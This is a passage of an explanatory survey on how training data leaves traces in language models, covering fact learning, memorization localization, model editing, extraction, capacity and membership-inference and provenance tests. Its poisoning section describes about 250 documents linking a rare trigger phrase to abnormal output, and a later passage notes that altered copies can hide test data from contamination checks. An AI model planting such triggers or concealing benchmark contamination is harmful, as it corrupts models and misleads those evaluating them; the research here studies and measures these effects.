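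In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated an experiment by Liu and colleagues that trains a model on altered near-duplicates of a text. Their model completed 74.4% of the original sequences word for word without having seen them unaltered.

One drawback of inserting text is that researchers choose the text and its timing. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) instead followed facts that occur naturally in the training data. They marked the mentions of each person, place or thing in Wikipedia text, pretrained models on it, and saved many checkpoints. They could then compare the facts a model gained or lost between checkpoints with the text it was trained on in that interval. How often a fact appeared mattered a great deal but did not fully explain when models learned it.

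### Stating a fact and using it

A model can assign a higher probability to a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights on invented facts. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that can use this fact should be able to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

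O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact in one of two ways. The repetitive version repeated the fact in two fixed formats. The varied version had 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then graded answers to new questions twice. The strict grading required the correct conclusion, while the lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the fact.

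After repetitive training, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often recited the fact without answering the question. After varied training, the difference was 3–4 points. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact. Training with only reworded questions and restatements, without any worked consequences, reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

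Varied training also preserved earlier facts far better than repetitive training. After learning twenty facts one after another, the 4-billion-weight model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if all the training had been varied, and 1% if it had all been repetitive. For a second set of facts, the figures were 36.8% and 2.9%.

To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues varied the training for an earlier fact and for the ten that followed it separately. These are the percentages of questions about the earlier fact that the model still answered correctly:

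| Training for the earlier fact | Ten later facts repetitive | Ten later facts varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the earlier fact survived depended on the later training, and how the model had first learned it made no clear difference. Variety itself may not be the cause, because repetitive training also moved the weights further, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for that. Even varied training damaged the model's performance on a set of unrelated tasks, where its score had dropped from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts.

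In 54 cases after repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact, but a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of its original increase in log-probability. Most of the wrong answers (68.8%) contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The earlier fact may still have been present while newer ones dominated the answers, much as "he" displaced "she" in the experiments by Li and Sreedhar. Alternatively, training on twenty strange statements may have made all such statements more probable. Measuring the log-probability of invented statements the model had never seen would help distinguish the two explanations.

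These models learned one fact at a time in fine-tuning, with nothing else in the data. In pretraining, each inserted passage shares its batch with thousands of others, so the percentages do not apply to it. Chang and colleagues also found that identical repetition raised the probability of paraphrased sentences more than varied text did, at least at first. Both results can be right, because a model may assign a higher probability to the correct ending of a sentence and still fail to draw a conclusion from it.

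### When a few examples are enough

Although models forget a lot during training, a few documents scattered over a long run can have a lasting effect if they are consistent and distinctive. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small visual pattern to a few training images from one class. Image classifiers learned to associate the pattern with that class from only a handful of these images.

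Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Poisoning means adding training examples to give a model an unwanted behaviour. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and inserted documents that linked a rare phrase to an abnormal response. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

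Earlier work had usually expressed the amount of poison as a share of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, confirmed an earlier finding that 0.01% can be enough for one type of attack, which would be 21 million tokens in their run. A larger dataset offers protection if the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of it, because that takes more documents as the dataset grows, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

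Part of the explanation is that training averages the data separately in each context the model can distinguish. If the same response follows a phrase in all 250 documents that contain it, that response has a 100% share in that context, whether the rest of the data contain a million documents or a billion. If the phrase also appeared in 250 other documents with ordinary continuations, the best probability for the abnormal response would be only about 50%.

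The same could happen with the Skerra lighthouse. Suppose that 401 pages date "the Skerra lighthouse" to 1871, and three others use an old name, "Hesk Tower", and date it to 1874. A model that does not connect the two names reaches its lowest loss by answering 1874 whenever a question uses the old name, because the 401 pages do not contradict the other three in that context. If the model learns that both names refer to the same building, the dates conflict, and 1874 loses most of its probability.

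The lack of contradicting examples explains why the best probability does not depend on dataset size, but not why about 250 documents are enough to reach it. A larger dataset might seem to require more poisoned documents, because a model has more time to forget each one when there is more ordinary text between them. Larger models may compensate by learning more from each exposure, as the 7-billion-weight model did in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Text that never uses the phrase may also disturb the association less than it disturbs ordinary facts. These experiments do not directly support either explanation, and the number of documents needed may not stay nearly constant for models much larger than 13 billion weights or for more complicated behaviours.

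Someone who knows the phrase can show the effect of the 250 documents with a single prompt. But if the documents are interchangeable, like the copied lighthouse pages, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's behaviour.

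## Looking for traces in weights and activations

Insertion experiments measure how a text changed a model's behaviour, but they don't show where in the network the change lies. If one example's trace were confined to part of the network, disabling that part should remove the example's effect and little else, while disabling an equally large part elsewhere should not remove that effect. Researchers have looked for such parts mainly by studying mislabelled images, passages that models reproduce word for word, and simple facts.

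### Mislabelled images

Many researchers used to think that image classifiers memorize odd examples in their last few layers. (A layer is one stage of the computation, and its output is the next layer's input.) *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with datasets in which 10% of the images had deliberately wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them.

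In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled 10% of images contributed about as much to the gradients as the other 90%, and pushed the weights in nearly the opposite direction. The cosine similarity between the two gradients (−1 means exactly opposite) stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels, and no single layer stood out as the one that learned them.

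Next, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining didn't include those images, so the frozen layers must already have contained the information needed to produce the wrong labels. If the wrong labels don't come back, the test is inconclusive, because the reset layer may have stored them or retraining may have found a different solution.

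Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, the computing units within a layer. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel, a group of units that apply the same filter across the image, as one neuron. For a given image, they switched off the neuron that mattered most to that image's label and least to a random batch of other images, and repeated this until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image also lowered the network's accuracy on other images less. In both groups, the neurons were scattered over several layers.

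This doesn't quite show that about five neurons store a wrong label. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, and much of the network probably pushes the output towards "cat", so a small disturbance may be enough to change the answer. The search also has to start from a known image to find the neurons that matter for it, so it can't be used to find an unknown image from a neuron.

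### Recited paragraphs

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for where GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights and public training data, stores whole paragraphs. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of training paragraphs and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original text. The model reproduced the continuation exactly for 442 paragraphs. For a comparison group of 12,422 paragraphs, it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

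Memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers, near the input, and non-memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the higher layers. To test whether this difference mattered, Stoehr and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients and trained only those, so that the model would stop reproducing the memorized paragraphs but keep its other continuations unchanged. This removed more of the memorized text and damaged other continuations less than training all the weights did. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work at all.

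The random control shows that changing just any small set of weights would not have the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the paragraph is stored in the high-gradient weights. These are by definition the weights where a small change affects the loss most, so changing them would be effective even if the paragraph also depended on many others.

One attention head, a part of a layer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, stood out in several analyses. It attended mostly to rare tokens, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token was. Rare words also mattered in a separate test that replaced one prompt token at a time. In a newsletter notice, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation made the model recite 45 fewer tokens correctly. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the head may compute a signature from a paragraph's rare words, which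 the model then uses to look up the rest of the paragraph, but they did not test this.

If they are right, the head helps the model recite many paragraphs and does not store any particular one. The paragraphs are also poor examples of single experiences, because those that Stoehr and colleagues published include sign-up notices and a baseball trademark statement, which probably appear on many web pages.

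Later studies disagree about which layers memorization depends on. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the evidence for lower layers with a study that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. It proposes that different forms of memorization depend on different layers, and notes that a memorized paragraph, unlike a single fact, is not encoded at a single point.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

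Several of these arguments assume that if changing a component changes the behaviour, the information must have been in that component. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used two existing methods to test this assumption on facts.

The first method, causal tracing, tries to find where a model holds a fact while answering. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then ran the model on the noisy prompt again, but restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and calculated how much of the lost probability came back:

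tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

For example, if restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54. A high value suggests that the activations in those layers carry the fact.

The second method, ROME, edits one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its developers chose the layer using average tracing results. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect for that fact.

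Hase and colleagues compared tracing effect with editing success for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, tracing results did correlate with editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

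An edit can therefore override a fact without changing where the model stores it. A successful edit shows that a component can control an answer, but not that training stored the answer there.

### Separating memorized material by curvature

Other researchers have tried to separate memorized material in general from what a model uses more widely. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, captures this but is far too large to compute for a language model, so they used an approximation.

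Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorized example tends to be sharply curved. When the loss is averaged over many examples, however, directions that affect the loss on only one example look flat, and directions shared by all of them look sharp. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized example and 0 for 9,999 others. Its average curvature is 0.01, much lower than that of a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example.

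Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices into components and ordered them by average curvature. In three of the later layers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, they removed the flattest components, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They tested the edited model on passages the model had recited before the edit, and compared the result with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. Truncated SVD removes the components that contribute least to the weight matrix and uses no data.

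| Method | Training passages still recited exactly | Historical quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The quotations test whether a method also works on memorized text it has not seen. Both methods that did not train on memorized passages did much better on this test than BalancedSubnet. Curvature was barely better than truncated SVD at this model size, but its advantage on quotations was clearer in a smaller model. Merullo and colleagues still needed examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

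The edit also weakened some abilities other than recitation. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logic tasks, but only 74–86% on questions that required recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of facts fell more for rare relations than for common ones. Flat components evidently serve many narrow purposes, including reciting training text.

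In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, a similar edit reduced the share of mislabelled images that the network classified under their wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it classified correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. With most of the memorization gone, the network usually classified these images by features they shared with other images.

This method separates memorized material as a class but cannot isolate one example, because it averages away the information that distinguishes examples. Measuring curvature separately for each example also has limits. In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature with respect to the input can be used to detect when a model has started to memorize, but not to tell how many copies of a particular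 image were in the data. The same paper links an example's leave-one-out effect to curvature, but the curvature is that of a model trained without the example.

### Reserving neurons before training

A different training procedure could give each example its own place in the network, even if standard training does not. Maini and colleagues tried this with a method they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons were always active during training. Each image also had a small set of extra neurons active only when that image was in the batch. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off all the extra neurons. Accuracy in reproducing the wrong labels in the training data fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network trained with ordinary dropout, which switches off random neurons, still memorized more than 99% of the wrong labels, as did a network with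 an equal share of its weights removed.

Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's long-tail argument.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to language models. They first tested how well existing methods could remove memorized text after ordinary training, using small models trained on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated items contained strings of random tokens. The methods could remove the random strings with little damage to the model, but removing ordinary stories also made it worse on new stories. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent tends to memorize by reusing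 features that the network needs for other purposes.

Their first attempt to prevent this allowed repeated stories to change only one group of neurons and all other text to change only the rest. The model learned less from the data overall, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories still damaged its predictions on new text. The other neurons had come to depend on them, even though the two groups had learned from different text.

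Memorization sinks avoid this by letting all text train a shared group of neurons. Each text also has an identifier that activates its own set of sink neurons whenever that text appears. Training on other texts disturbs what the shared neurons have memorized about this one, but its sink neurons are switched off during that training and do not change. Patterns common to many texts therefore continue to accumulate in the shared neurons, while details peculiar to one text tend to accumulate in its sinks.

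In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, standard training made the loss on repeated texts about 200 times lower than on comparable new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of this gap, and the models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. The method still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong.

Of these methods, the sinks come closest to giving one text its own place, although the gap did not close completely. The main test switched off the sinks for all texts together, so it does not show that one text can be removed while the others stay intact. The sinks also have to be part of the model from the start of training, so they can't help find traces in an ordinary model.

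### When a model learned about something

Activations may contain information about the order of training even if nobody can find where an example is stored. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model could not use what it learned in pretraining. Then they divided the aliases into six groups and trained on one group after another, going through each group's data five times.

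After the sixth stage, the researchers asked the model about every alias, using a question it had not seen in training, such as "What does xyz mean?", and recorded its activations at a fixed position in the text. They averaged the activations over the aliases in each group, which gave six points called centroids. When projected onto a plane, the centroids lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

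The horizontal axis of this plane was the average difference between the first and last centroids, so those two were bound to be far apart. But this choice did not determine the order of the middle four, and the same axis also ordered the groups in two further training runs that were not used to define it. An axis drawn through only the fifth and sixth centroids also put the other four in the right order.

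An average can show a pattern too weak to recognize in single cases, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on 80% of the aliases to tell whether each came from the first group or the last. On the remaining 20%, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were less accurate at telling neighbouring groups apart. Probes did no better than guessing when the model had trained on all six groups mixed from the beginning, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the labels.

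In a two-stage version, they fine-tuned the model itself to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra fine-tuning. The model can therefore use this information in its own computations, but the result does not show that it does so without such fine-tuning.

It is less clear exactly what the activations encode. When the model trained on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved it in that direction, so a group's position depends on the amount of training as well as on recency. The researchers suspected that the probes might just detect how confident the model was, but matching the groups on several measures of confidence and of activation size removed only part of the signal. After 30 more passes through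 all the data in mixed order, probe accuracy was still about 63%, even though the model had seen every group equally recently.

These results concern groups of facts about an alias. To test individual training examples, the researchers included every alias in both training stages, with different questions in each, and trained probes to identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared. The probes were only about 60% accurate, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. Even the more accurate probes for groups of facts give only a rough position in the training order. They do not recover a training text's content or source, or identify the example from which the model learned a fact. Training these probes also requires aliases whose stage is already known.

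### Two biographies of the same person

A model trained on contradictory data might store each version separately. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the model components that carry each version. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They fine-tuned four language models on all the biographies, and also trained a clean copy of each model without the contradicting biographies.

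GPT-2 XL, the model studied in most detail, came close to frequency matching on average. Across the people with two biographies, the mean probabilities of the two answers differed by only 1.7 percentage points. For individual people, however, the typical difference was 27 points, so the model usually gave one version a clearly higher probability.

Pham and colleagues tracked how the answer developed inside the model by converting the activations after each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell similarly in the clean model and the one trained on contradictions until about layer 40. It then kept falling in the clean model but rose in the other. The remaining three models showed a similar pattern near their final layers.

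Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the model's answer from the second biography's version to the first biography's. In one method, they copied the activations of a whole attention layer from the clean model. In another, they multiplied by five the output of the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the first version. They repeated the tests with texts about real subjects, in which they had replaced some facts with false ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

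| Model | Best single layer, fictional people | Best single layer, real subjects | Amplified heads, fictional people | Amplified heads, real subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Copying the activations of randomly chosen heads worked less well than copying those of the selected ones, so the selection mattered.

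The two versions clearly coexist in the sense that the model has not blended them into a third university, and the version it does not give is still available. It is less clear whether each has its own components. Pham and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that distinct circuits (groups of components that work together) may encode the competing facts. Their evidence is that they found no single set of heads that controlled the outcome for most people. But of the 30 heads that contributed most to one version, more than half were also among the top 30 for the other. With real subjects, even fewer heads were specific to one version.

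Pham and colleagues ran each experiment once and intervened only on attention, although earlier work attributes much of a model's factual recall to other parts of its layers. They also chose heads by their direct effect on the output, which may favour the last layers. Hase and colleagues showed that a model does not necessarily store an answer where an intervention can change it.

One of the interventions also worked with activations from a prompt about a different person, who had only one biography and whose university or employer matched the first version. When Pham and colleagues copied the outputs of the selected heads from that prompt, the answer switched in 77–99% of cases. If that prompt did not mention Niels Cavalli, the copied activations could supply the name of a university, but not a record of either of his biographies.

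## Testing finished models from outside

Retraining a model, inserting text into its data and inspecting its activations all require control over training or access to the weights. A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its archive usually has neither. It can only send prompts to the finished model and study the output, which on some services includes token probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the probability it assigns to any text, but few outsiders could repeat the training.

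Extraction tests can show that a finished model reproduces a passage, and membership inference estimates whether a passage was in the training data. A more recent test uses the order of the training data to check whether one model derives from another.

### Extracting passages and whole books

In the usual extraction test, a researcher prompts the model with the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the original text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that the success rate rises with model size, prompt length and the number of times the passage occurs in the training data. Each relation was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 raises the success rate about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A failed attempt with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not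 memorized a text.

A long exact continuation is much stronger evidence, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it produces a 50-token continuation with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.61. A model can be that certain because it has memorized the passage or because the passage follows a common template. When Bordt and Pawelczyk searched for training documents that a published checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B could continue word for word, they found many software licences and other boilerplate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses a comparison with matched unseen text that can help tell the two cases apart.

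That comparison matters less when a model reproduces a whole novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost all of that book's text from its first few words, without random sampling.

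This result is hard to explain unless the training data contained the novel's text in some form. But it does not show which copy the model learned from, and a famous novel probably appears in web data many times, in full or in quotation. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model keeps from a text that appears only once in its training data.

### How much a model could store

A few memorized novels take up very little of a large model's capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity by training models on random data. Random sequences share no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. The study covered hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

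The model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained for their insertion experiments had 1.5 billion weights, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 5.4 billion bits. Its training set had 210 billion tokens. The model's loss on new text was 2.61 nats per token, or about 3.77 bits, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record each token exactly, given the model's predictions. Recording the whole training set would therefore take about 790 billion bits, nearly 150 times the model's capacity.

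At 3.77 bits per token, the model has enough capacity to store about 29 million of the 4.2 billion passages in full, provided the capacity is divided unevenly. An even split would give each 50-token passage 1.3 bits, far too little to reproduce it. The real limit must be lower than 29 million, because the model also needs capacity for the grammar and general knowledge that brought its loss down to 2.61. A model can still memorize millions of passages while reducing most of its data to shared patterns. In a model with 70 billion weights, a 100,000-token novel would need less than two millionths of the capacity.

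Estimates of capacity vary with the material and the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning, and got up to 2.00 bits per weight on one model. That figure is a lower bound, because the measure ignores sequences that an adapter has only partly learned. Several adapters scored zero on the largest dataset, although training had clearly made at least one of those models better at predicting random sequences in general. Even at the highest of these estimates, the model in the example above could store less than 1% of its training set.

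### The likelihood-ratio test

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize in total, but does not show whether a particular text was in its training data. Membership inference tries to determine this from the model's output. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This can produce false positives when a text is easy to predict. A nursery rhyme, for example, may have a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy of it. As *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains, early methods used the same loss threshold for every example, and adjusting the threshold for each example greatly improves the results.

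The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, makes this adjustment. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. The tester trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some train with text x and others without it. The losses on x in each group form a distribution, usually approximated by a bell curve. The tester then measures the loss s that the model under investigation, called the target, has on x, and calculates

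Λ(x) = (probability density of s among models trained with x) / (probability density of s among models trained without x)

Suppose the average loss on a page about the Skerra lighthouse is 2.50 in models trained without it and 2.45 in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.44, Λ is about 2, meaning that this loss is about twice as likely if the page was in the training data. Someone who started with even odds should now put the probability that the page was included at about two thirds. LiRA thus measures the leave-one-out effect on the reference models and uses it to judge which group the target resembles.

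A tester who needs a yes-or-no answer sets a threshold for Λ. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members whose Λ exceeds it, and the true-positive rate is the share of members whose Λ does. In the Skerra example, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect only about 9% of members.

Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training examples they detect at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%. If an archive has a million articles and a company trained on 1,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, ten times the number of articles the company actually used. At low false-positive rates, most earlier methods detected few training examples, and LiRA detected about ten times as many.

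### Weak results on language models

LiRA requires training many reference models, which is too expensive for most people who study large language models. Researchers therefore tried cheaper tests that use only the finished model, and some reported high success rates. In the review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) pointed out that most of these evaluations used datasets collected after the model was trained. The non-members, meaning texts the model wasn't trained on, were often written after its training data ended. A test can then succeed by detecting newer topics and phrases, whether or not the model memorized anything.

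*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the tests that need less compute often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. It remained unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models contained too little evidence of single texts.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by running LiRA at a much larger scale. The researchers pretrained more than 4,000 models on web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. For most experiments they used 128 reference models, half of which had been trained on any given text.

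The main measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained in one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, so LiRA did better than guessing at every size, but never by much. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. Doubling the number of reference models, which was already above 128, improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would probably not have helped this method much.

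Training on the same data more than once did help the attack. Training a model with 44 million weights twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. In a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success on classifiers depends strongly on the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. This likely explains the improvement, because a language model that sees each text only once has similar losses on both.

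### Verdicts that change with the seed

A test's average success rate can hide how unstable its verdict on a single text is. To measure this instability, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same set of roughly 500,000 texts. They changed only the seed, which determined the order of the batches, and tested every copy with the same reference models. The AUC averaged 0.752 across the copies, with a standard deviation of only 0.007.

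The verdicts on individual texts varied far more. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half the copies giving a positive result. For 39.8% of the members, two copies chosen at random disagreed at least 40% of the time, so between 28% and 72% of the copies gave a positive result, even though every copy had trained on the text.

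These verdicts would often change if the developer repeated the training, but they are more informative than real coin flips. In these experiments, the members were a random half of a larger pool, so about 18.4% of the non-members should also be texts that would get coin-flip verdicts if they were members. Even if all the false positives fell on those texts, the test would flag only about 11% of them (2 divided by 18.4), compared with about 50% of the corresponding members. A positive verdict on such a text would therefore multiply the odds of membership by at least 4.6 on average. That might justify further investigation, but it would be poor evidence in court. A negative verdict would only roughly halve the odds.

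The test's highest scores were not reliable either. For the 140-million-weight model, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not members. The model was also unlikely to reproduce these texts. Hayes and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, so even that continuation would take about 150 attempts on average. For most of the texts, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³. A text can thus leave a detectable difference in the loss without being extractable.

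Hayes and colleagues also knew how the target model was trained and which texts were in its training data, so they could set the false-positive rate exactly. An outsider testing a commercial model would have to guess at the training procedure and find comparable texts that are certain not to be in the data.

### What counts as being in the data

Membership tests assume that a text either was or was not in the training data, but membership is hard to define. Liu and colleagues found that models can complete sequences even after researchers have deleted every exact copy from the training data. They examined a common type of definition, which counts a sequence as a member if it shares at least n consecutive tokens with the training data. To check for test questions in their training data, the developers of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, and the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared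 runs of 50 characters.

No choice of n works well for every purpose. Suppose the data contain a copy of a 50-token passage with every tenth token changed. The copy shares at most nine consecutive tokens with the original, so the original counts as a member if n is 5 but not if n is 10. Raising n excludes more near-duplicates like this one, while lowering it includes more texts that share only a common phrase with the data.

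Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned models on copies of a recent text in which they had randomly changed the case of letters. A person would still recognize the text, but unusual capitalization changes how it is split into tokens, so a search for shared runs would miss it. Many of the models still learned to complete the original. Cutting the text into short fragments surrounded by random tokens worked less well, and models mostly failed with fragments of 25 tokens. Larger models generally did better with the same altered data. A dishonest developer could use such methods to train a model on test answers while reporting that the test was not in the data.

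Near-duplicates can mislead honest developers too, so Liu and colleagues suggest that tests should also consider groups of similar sequences as possible members.

### A weak signal over a million examples

Weak evidence about single examples can become strong when a test combines many examples. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been scraped and written over, with faint traces of the older text. Models tend to remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and the test relies on this tendency.

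Suppose Alice trained a model on randomly shuffled data and suspects that Bob fine-tuned a copy of it and presented it as his own. She takes a large sample of her training sequences, notes when her model saw each one, and obtains the probability that Bob's model assigns to each. Then she calculates the rank correlation between training order and probability, which measures how consistently later sequences have higher probabilities. If Bob trained his model independently, the correlation should be close to zero, even if he used exactly the same texts, because Alice's shuffle had no influence on his model.

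The test needs no reference models to set its error rate. With n sequences and a correlation ρ, Alice calculates

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and a standard statistical distribution then gives the probability of a value at least this high by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations that were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, the results would be:

| Sequences | t | Probability by chance |
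| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The signal per sequence is the same in every row. Chance variation in the correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences, so a hundred times as many sequences make t ten times as large. A correlation of 0.01 is almost useless for a single sequence, because someone who used it to guess which half of training the sequence came from would be right about 50.3% of the time.

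At the lowest observed correlation, 0.001, a million sequences would give a t of only 1. Kuditipudi and colleagues strengthened the signal by subtracting an independent model's log-probabilities, which removes much of the variation that arises because some texts are easier to predict than others. With this change, they needed about a tenth as many sequences.

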